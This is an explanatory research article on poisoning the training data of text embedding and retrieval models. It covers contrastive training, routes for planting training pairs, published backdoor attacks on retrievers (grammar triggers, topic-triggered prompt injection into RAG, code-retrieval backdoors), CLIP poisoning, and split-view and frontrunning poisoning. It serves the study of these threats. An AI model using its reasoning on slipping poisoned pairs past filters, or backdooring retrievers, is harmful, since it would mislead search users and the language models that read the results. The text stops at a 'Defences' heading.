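# How attackers could get into the training data of text embedding and retrieval models

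## What are embedding and retrieval models trained on, and why would anyone tamper with it?

A text embedding model is a neural network that turns a piece of text into a vector, a list of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, so that texts with related meanings lie close together. To use these vectors for search, a retriever computes one for every passage in a collection in advance and stores them in an index. When a query arrives, the retriever computes its vector and returns the passages whose vectors are nearest. Nearness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Because the comparison does not depend on shared words, a search for "car won't start in the cold" can return a page on weak batteries.

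Website search, help desks and code search use retrievers. Retrieval-augmented generation also uses them to find relevant texts, which software adds to a language model's prompt so that the model can answer from material outside its own training. In both cases, only the few top-ranked passages get read.

Embedding models learn from examples which texts to treat as similar, and a modest number of examples can change them considerably. In *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy*, González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak (2025) trained a general-purpose language model with one pass over 24,347 scientific abstracts, which raised its embeddings' average score on a set of standard tests from 38.9 to 51.8 per cent. Those abstracts were all of the additional training text, so the result is little evidence of what a handful of planted examples could do in a much larger collection.

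### Contrastive training

Embedding and retrieval models are trained on pairs of a query and a passage that the developer presents as belonging together, such as a question and its answer. Contrastive training pulls each query and its passage closer together and pushes other passages, called negatives, away from the query. Developers don't have to collect most negatives separately, because they reuse the passages from other pairs in the same batch (the group of examples processed in one step). They also add hard negatives, which they choose because they look relevant but don't answer the query.

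The standard objective is the InfoNCE loss, a number that training tries to make small. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, used it in this form to train E5, a model whose recipe many later developers followed:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{s(q_i,\,p_i)}}{e^{s(q_i,\,p_i)}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{s(q_i,\,p^-_{ij})}}, \qquad s(q,p)=\frac{\cos(\mathbf{E}_q,\mathbf{E}_p)}{\tau}$$

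Here *n* is the number of training pairs, *q<sub>i</sub>* is the query in pair *i*, *p<sub>i</sub>* is its passage, and *p⁻<sub>ij</sub>* is the *j*-th of that query's *m* negatives. **E**<sub>q</sub> and **E**<sub>p</sub> are the vectors the model computes for a query and a passage, and *s* is their cosine similarity divided by the temperature τ, a small constant that magnifies differences between scores. Wang and colleagues set τ to 0.01, and González-Márquez and colleagues set it to 0.05. The fraction inside the logarithm is the true passage's share of the total score, so the loss approaches zero as that share approaches 1.

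The example below uses one query, "how do I descale a kettle?", with its matching passage, two negatives and a τ of 0.05. The cosines are invented.

| Passage | Role | Cosine | Cosine ÷ τ | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for descaling with vinegar | True passage | 0.80 | 16 | 88.1% |
| Advice on choosing a new kettle | Hard negative | 0.70 | 14 | 11.9% |
| Advertisement for a beach resort | Easy negative | 0.20 | 4 | 0.0005% |

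The loss for this query is −log(0.881), or about 0.13. Training pushes each negative away from the query in proportion to its share, so almost all of the push is on the kettle-buying advice, and the resort advertisement, already far away, hardly moves. This is why developers look for hard negatives.

The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. Training pulls whatever text stands in the place of *p<sub>i</sub>* towards the query. Suppose an attacker adds a poisoned pair that joins the kettle query to the resort advertisement, with the vinegar instructions among the negatives. With the same cosines, the loss rises to about 12.1, and the pull on the advertisement is roughly eight times as strong as the earlier pull on the vinegar passage. Such a crude forgery is easy to spot, since even a half-trained model ranks the advertisement near the bottom. A more careful attacker would use an aligned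 poisoned pair, one whose passage answers its query (the literature calls such attacks "clean-label").

Borrowed negatives have a side effect that may help an attacker. Wang and colleagues trained with batches of 32,768 pairs, so at each step every passage served as a negative for more than thirty thousand unrelated queries. A planted passage would too, so ordinary training would tend to push it away from queries the attacker never meant to affect and keep the planted association narrow. This is an inference from the loss, not a finding from a poisoning experiment.

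### Pre-training, then fine-tuning

Contrastive training needs many pairs, and human judgements of relevance are expensive, so developers usually begin with weak supervision. They take pairs from the structure of existing text and assume that the two halves belong together. For E5, Wang and colleagues paired Reddit posts with comments, Stack Exchange questions with upvoted answers, Wikipedia section titles with their text, scientific titles with abstracts, and web page titles with page contents. They gathered about 1.3 billion pairs, most of them from Reddit and from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept about 270 million after filtering.

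Fine-tuning follows, using far fewer but higher-quality pairs, generally with hard negatives. The E5 team used three labelled datasets, including MS MARCO, a large collection of web-search questions with relevant passages, and Natural Questions. On BEIR, a benchmark that combines many public retrieval tests, the mid-sized E5 model averaged 42.9 after pre-training alone and 48.7 after fine-tuning. BM25, a classic formula based on matching words, scored 41.7, so pre-training on scraped pairs was enough to produce a working search engine without relevance labels.

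Many developers now add distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the similarity scores of a larger "teacher" model. Poisoned pairs could also enter through the teacher's own training data.

### What current models train on

Four models released in 2025 and 2026 were trained on different mixes of data. Nussbaum and Duderstadt (2025), in *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models*, built Nomic Embed v2 from public data. At Alibaba, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, used a language model to generate their weakly supervised pairs, whereas earlier teams had collected such pairs from forums and papers. IBM's training data, described in *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (Awasthy, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), comes from all four kinds of source. The French company LightOn used data from the open web. Sourty, Chaffin and colleagues (2026),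 in *DenseOn with the LateOn*, tracked down 34 public sources that Alibaba had named in a 2024 report without releasing the data, and published the reconstructed dataset.

| Model | Web pairs | Public datasets for fine-tuning | Company data | Text written by language models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic Embed v2 (February 2025) | 1.6 billion, from web crawls, news and an earlier Nomic collection | 1.03 million pairs, including 485,120 from MS MARCO | None listed | None listed | Nussbaum and Duderstadt |
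| Qwen3 Embedding (June 2025) | Synthetic pairs take their place | Labelled sets, alongside synthetic pairs | None listed | About 150 million pairs; about 12 million of them reused in fine-tuning | Zhang and colleagues |
| Granite Multilingual R2 (May 2026) | Page titles with page text; no count given | Sets with permissive licences, without MS MARCO; no count given | IBM product documentation | Questions and answers in 18 languages, plus reasoning questions | Awasthy and colleagues |
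| DenseOn and LateOn (July 2026) | 1.4 billion, cut to 665 million | 1.88 million pairs from seven datasets | None listed | Translations into eight languages, for the multilingual versions | Sourty and colleagues |

Microsoft's Harrier, also from 2026, combines the approaches at larger scale. Microsoft trained it on more than two billion examples plus synthetic data from OpenAI's GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model*.

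The columns overlap more than the table shows. About a quarter of Nomic's 1.03 million fine-tuning pairs (249,856) come from Stack Overflow, where anyone can register and post, even though fine-tuning data has a reputation for being clean and expert-made. Synthetic data is also tied to public text, because a language model needs a seed document to write a query about. Awasthy and colleagues took their seed documents from Wikipedia, arXiv, PubMed and two Stack Exchange sites, among other places.

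Developers also reuse training data from earlier models. Three months after the LightOn release, Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt (2026), in *UIBK-Embedding*, trained a new retriever at the University of Innsbruck on a sample of 331 million pairs from LightOn's pre-training collection and on 1.56 million of its fine-tuning queries. They then expanded the fine-tuning set with another 564,000 pairs from the pre-training collection, including Reddit posts with replies and Stack Exchange questions with answers. A pair that was one of hundreds of millions in LightOn's collection could therefore end up in another team's much smaller fine-tuning set.

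### What an attacker would gain

A backdoor is more useful to an attacker than making a retriever worse at everything, because developers would see general damage in their next benchmark run. A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when a query contains a particular feature, called the trigger, such as a company's name, a medical condition or an odd phrase. On every other query the model performs as well as its competitors, so it passes its tests and goes into service.

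The attacker decides which results rank highest for the chosen queries. A person searching for a product might find one seller's page above all the independent reviews, or the critical reviews pushed down to the fifth page of results. The consequences can go further when a language model reads the results, because it writes its answer from the retrieved passages. It may reword a planted claim fluently and leave out the clues, such as a strange web address or a shabby layout, that would put a human reader on guard. A retrieved passage may also contain instructions aimed at the language model. The attacker needs no access to that model in any of these cases.

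### Poisoned training data and poisoned indexes

An attacker can get a bad passage in front of a reader more directly by adding it to the collection that a trained retriever searches, for example by editing a wiki, publishing a web page or uploading a file to a shared drive. This is index poisoning. Researchers often call it corpus poisoning, which can be confusing because "corpus" can also mean training data. Index poisoning doesn't change the model's weights. It affects one collection at a time, can take effect as soon as the index updates, and ends when someone deletes the passage.

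Poisoned training pairs have no effect until a developer trains a model on them, which may take months or never happen. If the poisoning works, it changes the model itself, so every copy of the checkpoint (the saved weights that others download) has the altered behaviour, and cleaning up a single search collection does not remove it.

Whether an attacker needs to poison both the training data and the index depends on the passage. A retriever can return only what its index contains, so a new text has to get into the index, where poisoned training can then help it outrank other passages. For a search engine that crawls the open web, publishing the page may be enough to get it indexed; for a company's internal document store, getting it in could be harder than poisoning the training data. Poisoning the training data is enough on its own when the desired passage is already in the index, such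 as an outdated safety notice or a real but one-sided article, or when the attacker wants to bury a passage. If the attacker can write a passage that an untouched retriever already ranks highly, they only need to get it into the index. This is a reason to doubt that attackers would target training data, since those with an easy way into the index may not need a slower method.

### Four routes, and how to judge them

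An outsider can post text on forums, question-and-answer sites and web pages, and wait for developers to mine it for training pairs. An attacker can also alter a public dataset that many developers download, or publish a tampered copy of it. If a language model writes the training queries, an attacker can plant seed documents that shape them. A vendor, contractor or insider who fine-tunes a model for a customer can add poisoned pairs or hand over a checkpoint that contains a backdoor.

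One way to compare attacks is by the money, time, skill and access they require. For example, an attacker can open a forum account for free, which is easier than getting a position inside a supplier.

It matters which part of the training set an attacker can reach, because the same number of poisoned pairs makes up a larger share of a smaller part. A thousand poisoned pairs would be 0.00015 per cent of LightOn's 665 million pre-training pairs, but 0.05 per cent of its 1.88 million fine-tuning pairs, a share some 350 times as large. A pair's influence also depends on how often its source is sampled, and developers seldom sample sources strictly in proportion to their size. *Granite Embedding Models* (2025), IBM's first report on the series, describes drawing batches from each dataset with a probability proportional to the dataset's size raised to a power α, and reports that 0.5 worked best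 for English. With that setting and two datasets of 100 million and 1 million pairs, the smaller holds 1 per cent of the pairs but supplies 9 per cent of the batches. A poisoned pair in a small, specialised source can therefore have about nine times the influence that its share of the data suggests.

Who could notice the tampering also depends on the route. A moderator may delete a suspicious post, a dataset's maintainers may see an unexplained change, and a developer may filter out the pair or catch the finished model misbehaving. People outside the company can inspect the training pairs only if it publishes them, and few companies do. Nussbaum and Duderstadt compared nine multilingual models, and only Nomic's had open pre-training data. However, attackers can also use a published recipe to see which sources to target.

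## How much access do the published attacks assume?

An attacker who wants to backdoor a retriever may be able to control the training pairs, the training run (the code, settings and weights) or the collection that the finished retriever searches. A forum user can influence a few of the pairs and perhaps a few pages in the collection. A company that trains a model and gives it away controls every pair and the whole run. Most published backdoor attacks on retrievers assume access closer to the company's than to the forum user's. Experiments that restrict the attacker to data either let them supply a large share of it or don't report the share.

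### The grammar-error attack

*Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing an attacker who can only tamper with data. The attacker alters training pairs and plants passages in the searched collection, but doesn't control the training run or see the model's weights. A grammar mistake in the query triggers the attack. In one example, the question "What college do John Nash went to?" retrieved a planted passage about a student's internship at NASA, while the correctly written question retrieved a passage naming Princeton.

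To build the backdoor, Long and colleagues took ordinary pairs of questions and passages and inserted mistakes into both halves, using 27 types of error found in essays by learners of English. Each passage still answered its question, so the poisoned pairs were aligned. Because contrastive training pulls the halves of each pair together, the model also learned to match text containing mistakes with other text containing mistakes. They then inserted similar mistakes into 10,000 of the roughly 21 million passages in a Wikipedia collection. They counted the attack as successful if at least one of the 10,000 appeared among the top results.

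In tests on five question-answering datasets, the researchers poisoned 20 per cent of the training pairs for DPR, an early and widely copied retriever. The numbers of poisoned pairs below are calculated from the dataset sizes, assuming that each model was trained on only one dataset.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs | Correct passage in top 5, clean model | Correct passage in top 5, backdoored model | Planted passage in top 5, clean queries | Planted passage in top 5, queries with mistakes |
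|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58,900 | 11,800 | 68.50% | 67.37% | 0.53% | 18.92% |
| SQuAD | 70,100 | 14,000 | 33.48% | 34.06% | 1.46% | 52.22% |
| TriviaQA | 60,400 | 12,100 | 70.51% | 71.09% | 0.79% | 41.89% |
| WebQuestions | 2,400 | 480 | 59.50% | 59.74% | 0.30% | 12.50% |
| CuratedTREC | 1,100 | 220 | 69.88% | 68.88% | 0.43% | 8.79% |

On clean queries the backdoored models stayed within about one percentage point of the clean ones.

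In their abstract, Long and colleagues give a poisoning rate of "only 0.048%", which is the planted share of the searched collection (10,000 passages out of 21 million). The poisoned share of the training pairs was about 400 times as large. Each passage is 100 words long, so even this small share of the collection amounts to a million words of planted text.

For their main results, Long and colleagues also do not report how often the clean DPR model returned planted passages for queries with mistakes, so some of the measured success could come simply from badly written texts resembling each other. They did run this control on another retriever, Contriever, after a short fine-tuning. The clean model returned a planted passage in the top five for 1.56 per cent of queries with mistakes, and the backdoored model did so for 8.86 per cent. The poisoning clearly had an effect, but a much smaller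 one than the SQuAD figure suggests.

The attack's success depended heavily on the negatives, which the developer chooses. DPR normally mixes borrowed negatives with hard negatives found with BM25. On WebQuestions, this mixture gave the 12.50 per cent in the table. Success fell to 3.45 per cent with borrowed negatives alone and rose to 59.94 per cent with hard negatives alone. When a fifth of the pairs are poisoned, a batch contains many poisoned passages, and each serves as a negative for the other poisoned queries. Training then pushes faulty queries away from faulty passages, which partly counteracts the attack. Hard negatives come mostly from clean text, so they don't have this effect. Long and colleagues checked this explanation with a smaller mixture of both types. When they kept poisoned passages out of the borrowed negatives, success rose from 10.33 to 50.10 per cent.

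Hard negatives also made the backdoor easier to discover by accident. When the model was trained with no other negatives, it returned planted passages even for 14.47 per cent of clean queries.

Long and colleagues tried other poisoning rates on WebQuestions, from 5 to 50 per cent. Success generally rose with the rate, though not between 15 and 30 per cent. The lowest rate they tested, 5 per cent, is about 120 pairs on that dataset.

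### Supplying the dataset or the model

*Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Clop and Teglia, 2024), from the French technology group Thales, assumes an attacker who gives the victim a complete fine-tuning dataset and a collection containing one malicious document. The victim then trains the retriever on that dataset, which includes poisoned pairs that match queries about a chosen topic, either Alzheimer's disease or nutrition, with the malicious document. The document contains instructions for the language model that will read it. Because the topic itself is the trigger, ordinary users would activate the backdoor without knowing.

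After fine-tuning, the malicious document ranked first for 97 to 100 per cent of queries on the chosen topic, both in a medical collection of 3,633 documents and in a general one of more than five million. Precision on other queries was almost the same whether the fine-tuning data was clean or poisoned. Clop and Teglia compared this attack with index poisoning, using a few planted documents on the topic. A planted document ranked first for 63 per cent of Alzheimer's queries in the small collection and 17 per cent in the large one. For nutrition, a broader subject with no single keyword, the figures were 14 and 6 per cent.

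The attack probably succeeded so often partly because the model was trained on the same document it later had to find, whereas Long and colleagues' retrievers had to generalise to new passages. Clop and Teglia also trained only the half of the model that encodes queries, so the document's vector stayed fixed and training only had to move queries on the topic towards it. They do not report the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the dataset, so the minimum an attacker would need is unknown from this experiment. They consider the attack harder to carry out than index poisoning because the victim has to fine-tune on the attacker's data.

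*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker even more control. It studies systems that retrieve code examples for a language model to imitate. In its attack, VenomRACG, the attacker fine-tunes a code retriever, publishes the checkpoint as a useful model, and also gets ten insecure code snippets into the victim's collection. The trigger is a common word in the programmer's request, such as "file", "get" or "given". The fine-tuning teaches the retriever to link that word with a rare name in the planted code.

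In the paper's best-known result, with planted code equal to 0.05 per cent of the collection, the retriever put a planted snippet in its top five for 51.29 per cent of targeted requests. The paper is inconsistent about what the attacker knew. According to the text, the attacker knew the contents of the collection. According to the results table, the attacker did not, and a better-informed attacker using the same word reached 36.64 per cent. For the word "file", the informed attacker did better, as expected, with 50.04 per cent against 39.41 per cent.

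Here too, the small percentage is a share of the index. Li and colleagues state no single poisoning rate for the training data, but they altered every training pair whose query contained the chosen word, and each of the three words occurs in 6.28 to 7.99 per cent of queries. If the words are equally common in the 412,178 training pairs, the attack altered roughly 26,000 to 33,000 of them. That share of the training pairs is more than a hundred times the planted snippets' share of the index.

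That much access does not guarantee a strong backdoor. Li and colleagues also ran two earlier attacks on code search with the same limit of ten planted snippets, and neither got a planted snippet into the top five for more than 4 per cent of targeted requests. Success also depended on the number of planted snippets. With VenomRACG and the word "file", the informed attacker's success rate rose from 12.22 per cent with one snippet to 82.65 per cent with a hundred.

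Other attacks assume similar access. *TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who trains the retriever, plants texts in its database and offers the result for download. In *Your RAG is Unfair* (Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025), the attacker compromises the query encoder during pre-training and adds documents once the system is in service. The attacker in *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) plants no documents but has full control of the published weights.

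| Attack | Controls training pairs | Controls training run | Plants text in the collection | Poisoned share of training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Yes | No | 10,000 passages | 20% |
| Clop and Teglia | Yes, supplies the whole dataset | No | 1 document | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 10 snippets | About 6% to 8% (inferred) |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None | About 9% |

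The attackers with more control over training needed to plant less text. The experiments used different collections, triggers and measures of success, so the table can't show how much index access a given amount of training access replaces. Still, none of these attackers resembles someone who posts a few hundred answers on a public forum and has no further contact with the developer.

### What image-text encoders show

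No published experiment appears to have poisoned a text retriever's training data at web scale. The closest evidence comes from image-text encoders such as OpenAI's CLIP, which place pictures and captions in one vector space so that a written query can retrieve a matching picture. These encoders are trained with the same InfoNCE loss as text retrievers. CLIP's 400 million training pairs also came from the internet, with little checking.

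Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked encoders of this kind using datasets of 3 million and 15 million captioned images. None of their poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy on ordinary images. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), they needed to poison less than 0.1 per cent of the training data, far below any rate that Long and colleagues tried. However, Carlini and Terzis's trigger was a patch on an image, which has no direct equivalent for a text retriever.

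In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), Yao, Zhao and colleagues put the trigger in the text. Their attacker can upload image-text pairs but doesn't know the model's design and can't make a developer collect the uploads. *BadCLIP++* (2026) also describes access to the data alone as more realistic than control of the training run, because developers cannot thoroughly clean such large datasets. In one test, Yao and colleagues paired each of 20 boat pictures with five captions about other things and added a rare two-letter string to the captions, making 100 poisoned pairs among a million, or 0.01 per cent. After training, a boat picture was the top result for 92.66 per cent of captions containing the string, compared with 0.38 per cent for an unpoisoned model.

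Less careful poisoning also worked, with a success rate of 72.13 per cent when Yao and colleagues added the same string to randomly chosen captions. On a second, noisier dataset, the two methods reached 70.62 and 50.47 per cent.

The trigger brought up ordinary test images that the attacker had not planted. Poisoned training data alone was therefore enough to promote material already in the collection. None of the data-only tests on text retrievers attempted this.

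Several features of the experiment made the attack easier than it would be against a commercial text retriever. The test collection had only 25 pictures of each type of object, so a boat picture had few competitors. Nobody would type the two-letter string by accident, although a full sentence politely asking for high-quality results also worked as a trigger. Yao and colleagues trained their encoder from scratch, while developers of text retrievers normally start from a language model that already encodes a great deal about which texts are related. A million pairs is also only 0.25 per cent of what CLIP trained on.

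### From percentages to numbers of pairs

An attacker who posts online controls the number of poisoned pairs but not their share of the training set. The table converts the 0.01 per cent of the boat experiment and the 20 per cent of the grammar-error attack into numbers of pairs for four training sets. The last column shows what percentage of each set 11,800 pairs would be, the number that Long and colleagues poisoned in Natural Questions.

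| Training set | Pairs | 0.01% | 20% | Share made up by 11,800 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, as used by Long and colleagues | 58,900 | 6 | 11,800 | 20% |
| LightOn, fine-tuning | 1.88 million | 188 | 376,000 | 0.63% |
| E5, pre-training | 270 million | 27,000 | 54 million | 0.0044% |
| LightOn, pre-training | 665 million | 66,500 | 133 million | 0.0018% |

No outside attacker could plant 54 million pairs. An automated campaign could conceivably plant 27,000, but that many would have to remain after filtering. E5's developers kept only about one in five of the pairs they gathered, so at that rate the attacker would need to plant around 130,000. Well-written aligned pairs might survive more often.

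Whether an attacker needs numbers like these depends on whether a backdoor requires a certain share of the training data or a certain number of examples. For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) supports the second possibility. In its fine-tuning experiments, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 per cent whether there were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 clean examples. The poisoned share fell from several per cent to under 0.1 per cent with little effect, although the learning rate did change the number of poisoned examples needed. If retrievers behave the same way, the percentages in the published attacks are far higher than an attacker would need in a large training set.

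Other results are less encouraging for an attacker. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), another study of language models, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data left a backdoor that fired on 20 per cent of prompts after all the later stages of training. At 0.01 per cent and below, it fired on at most 1.4 per cent. These results are compatible with the constant-number finding, because a lower percentage of the same data is also a smaller number of examples, but they suggest that the number can be large when the backdoor has to survive further training. An older study of classifiers, *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), found that larger training sets seemed harder to poison even at a fixed percentage. However, those attacks aimed to lower a model's overall accuracy, which requires outweighing far more clean data than teaching it a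 narrow association with a rare trigger does.

Small retriever experiments repeat their training data. Yao and colleagues' encoder was trained for ten passes over a million pairs, so it saw 100 poisoned pairs a total of 1,000 times. A run over hundreds of millions of pairs typically makes far fewer passes, so each poisoned pair has fewer chances to affect the model.

A poisoned pair may be more effective when fewer others share its training batch. At a 20 per cent poisoning rate, a batch of 128 pairs contains about 25 poisoned ones, which oppose one another in the way Long and colleagues observed. At 0.01 per cent, a batch of 512, the size Yao and colleagues used, would usually contain at most one, and even E5's batches of 32,768 would contain about three. Simple extrapolation from results at 20 per cent may therefore underestimate how well an attack works at low rates, but no retriever experiment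 has tested this.

The effect of pairs planted in the pre-training data must also survive fine-tuning on cleaner material. Yao and colleagues trained their poisoned encoder for ten more rounds on 100,000 clean pairs, and the success rate of the two-letter trigger fell only from 92.66 to 90.66 per cent. SafeCLIP, a defence that separates suspicious pairs during pre-training, cut it to 29.72 per cent. Fine-tuning a text retriever usually involves more than 100,000 pairs, along with hard negatives. This might erase the planted association, or leave it largely intact if the pairs and negatives are all clean text. Researchers could settle much of this by planting a fixed number of poisoned pairs in training sets of increasing size and testing each retriever before and after fine-tuning.

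## Can an outsider plant training pairs through forums, question-and-answer sites and web pages?

Anyone can comment on Reddit, answer a question on Stack Exchange or put up a web page, and developers have taken training pairs from all three. To become a training pair, a planted text has to stay online until somebody copies the site, fall within the dates a developer chooses, and pass the developer's filters. E5's developers published their sources, dates and filtering rules, so we can work out what would happen to a planted text at each step.

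### How a post becomes a training pair

Wang and colleagues paired Reddit posts with their comments, web page titles with the page text, and questions with upvoted answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. The first item in each pair was the query and the second was the passage. The team also looked for matching passages within the same web page.

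An attacker has more control over some of these pairs than others. The owner of a web page writes both the query and the passage, but someone who replies to an existing question writes only the passage, because another user has already written the query.

Wang and colleagues then used simple rules to remove some of the material. They dropped Reddit comments that were longer than 4,096 characters or had a score below 1. Reddit gives every new comment one point for its author's own vote, so a comment that nobody else votes on passes the score rule. It fails only if other users' downvotes outnumber their upvotes. A Stack Exchange answer starts at zero, so it needs at least one upvote from another account.

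Wang and colleagues processed web pages with a tool that identifies the language, removes duplicates and measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Garbled text and lists of keywords tend to have high perplexity, and the team discarded them. Fluent prose passes whether or not it is true. The filter might catch some of the triggers in published attacks, such as a rare string of letters or a passage full of grammar mistakes. However, the team describes using it only on web pages, not on Reddit, where mistakes are common anyway.

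After filtering, web pages supplied 69 million of E5's roughly 270 million pre-training pairs, Reddit 60 million and Stack Exchange 19 million. More than half of the pairs therefore came from places where an outsider can publish. The largest source was scientific papers, with 90 million pairs. Pre-training used at most the first 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text, so anything after that in a long comment had no effect.

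### The consistency filter

A final filter cut the 1.3 billion pairs to about 270 million. Wang and colleagues trained a first model on all 1.3 billion pairs, then used it to rank each query's paired passage against a million random passages. They kept a pair only if its passage came first or second.

Wang and colleagues built this consistency filter to remove noise, such as a joke posted in reply to a serious question. It relies on neural networks' tendency to learn regular patterns before they memorise exceptions, which lets a partly trained model recognise pairs that don't fit. The team did not test the filter against an attacker, so the following estimate is an inference from its design.

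Let *r* be the share of all passages that the first model places closer to the query than the paired passage. A random pool of a million contains on average λ = 10<sup>6</sup>*r* of these rivals, and the pair survives if the pool contains no more than one:

$$P(\text{kept}) \approx e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda), \qquad \lambda = 10^{6}\,r$$

The table shows the formula's results for four passages that someone might pair with the query "how do I descale a kettle?". The counts of closer passages are invented.

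| Passage | Closer passages among 1.3 billion | Expected number in the pool | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descaling instructions that recommend one shop's product | 130 | 0.1 | 99.5% |
| General article on limescale | 1,300 | 1 | 74% |
| "Honestly, just buy a new one" | 6,500 | 5 | 4% |
| Advertisement for a beach resort | 650 million | 500,000 | Practically zero |

The filter would almost certainly drop the resort advertisement as a mismatched pair and keep the instructions with the product recommendation as an aligned one. The model checks only whether the passage fits the query better than random text does, and a random pool contains very little about kettles, so the planted answer doesn't have to be the best one on the web, or even an honest one.

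Popular subjects would be harder for an attacker. If the collection held a million passages about losing weight, about 770 of them would be in the pool, and a planted passage would have to rank above all but one. The third row of the table also suggests that the filter removed four-fifths of the pairs, nearly all presumably genuine, because many real replies are short or vague. A carefully written planted answer could easily be more likely to pass the filter than an average comment.

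The filter may have another weakness, because the first model was trained on the same pairs it later checked. A single mismatched pair would have little effect on it. But if several thousand pairs all joined the same phrase to the same kind of passage, the model might learn that pattern before it ranked them. No experiment has tested how many pairs this would take.

Developers have good reason to filter this way even if it offers little protection. In a test with a million training pairs, filtering raised E5's average score on six retrieval datasets from 34.9 to 40.7. With the full collection, the gain was smaller, from 50.0 to 51.6, but the model trained on filtered data used only about a fifth of the collection. Other developers have filtered less strictly. LightOn, for example, kept nearly half of its pairs.

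### Old dumps and fresh crawls

A new post can't get into an existing copy of a site. Wang and colleagues used Reddit data from 2018 to August 2022 and one Common Crawl snapshot from August 2022, so a comment posted that September could not have reached the model. Their Wikipedia text came from a version that another team had released in 2020.

E5's Reddit data came from Pushshift, an independent archive. Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites, reports that Reddit cut off Pushshift's access on 1 May 2023, but the older data continued to circulate as torrents. Another independent project, Arctic Shift, now publishes new dumps monthly. It released its May 2026 data on 11 June, according to GitPedia's *Arctic shift*. *Arctic Shift Reddit Archive*, a converted copy on the model- and data-sharing site Hugging Face, covers every public Reddit community from December 2005 to February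 2026.

Stack Exchange used to publish its data openly on the Internet Archive, where E5's developers got theirs. The last release there was in April 2024, according to heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*. People who download the data from the company now have to confirm that they will not use it to train a large language model. They also have to log in, as the blogger Mendhak explains in *We should probably start taking backups of Stack Overflow*. Volunteers publish copies that don't require a login, and one of these, *Stack Exchange data dump*, contains posts up to 31 March 2026. Developers can also pay Stack Overflow for the data, which it advertises as continuous access to new posts, along with feedback signals from users and moderators.

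Fresh web pages are the easiest of the three to obtain. In August, Common Crawl (2026) released a new crawl with about 85 tebibytes of compressed page data that anyone can download.

New posts can therefore still reach public dumps, but developers don't necessarily use the latest ones. LightOn worked from a 2024 list of sources, so a post written in 2026 could get into its collection, and into the Innsbruck model built on it, only if LightOn downloaded an updated version of a source. The restrictions on Stack Exchange data may also lead cautious companies to stay with the April 2024 release, which contains no later posts.

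IBM's model appears more open to new material because it was trained partly on scraped web pages. However, *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* gives no crawl dates, so an outsider cannot tell how recent a page would need to be.

This uncertainty matters less to a patient attacker. An answer that solves a real problem can stay online for years, through many dumps and crawls, because nobody has much reason to delete it. A dump or crawl would have to copy obvious spam before a moderator found it.

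### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied two ways around the problem of timing. An attacker can change material after a dataset's creators have collected it, or edit a page just before somebody copies it.

The first attack, called split-view poisoning, targets datasets of images and captions. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, many of these datasets contain captions and web addresses but not the images, so each user has to download the images from those addresses. If the owner of a domain lets its registration lapse, an attacker can buy the domain and put a different image at the old address.

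Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets for expired domains that were for sale. They calculated that, for $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but even new ones were vulnerable. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and on the day of its release, expired domains costing less than $1,000 already accounted for 0.1 per cent of its images.

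The researchers also checked whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. They bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded the requests they received, without serving any altered images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

To measure the effect on a model, the researchers trained an image-text encoder on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each target, they kept 1,000 captions but replaced all the matching images with a single unrelated picture. Those 1,000 pairs made up 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. The model then gave that picture the wrong label the researchers had chosen in 60 per cent of cases. In a similar test, a safety filter flagged about 90 per cent of the chosen harmless pictures as sexual or otherwise unsafe.

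This poisoning rate is far lower than in any published attack on a text retriever, and the encoder was also trained contrastively. But the task was easier, because the model trained on each poisoned pair 32 times and the researchers tested it on the same picture. A backdoor in a retriever would have to work on queries that were not in its training data.

In the second attack, frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits Wikipedia shortly before the site makes one of its regular snapshots. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot, and developers train on snapshots. Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could estimate when it would copy a particular article, usually to within about half an hour.

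They combined those estimates with 18 months of edit history and calculated that about 6.5 per cent of well-timed malicious edits would get into a snapshot of the English Wikipedia. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. The researchers made no malicious edits. Their calculation leaves out account blocks and limits on how fast a person can edit, so an attempt to change thousands of articles would probably have a lower success rate. An attacker targeting a few articles could try again with each new snapshot.

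#### Defences, and what applies to text

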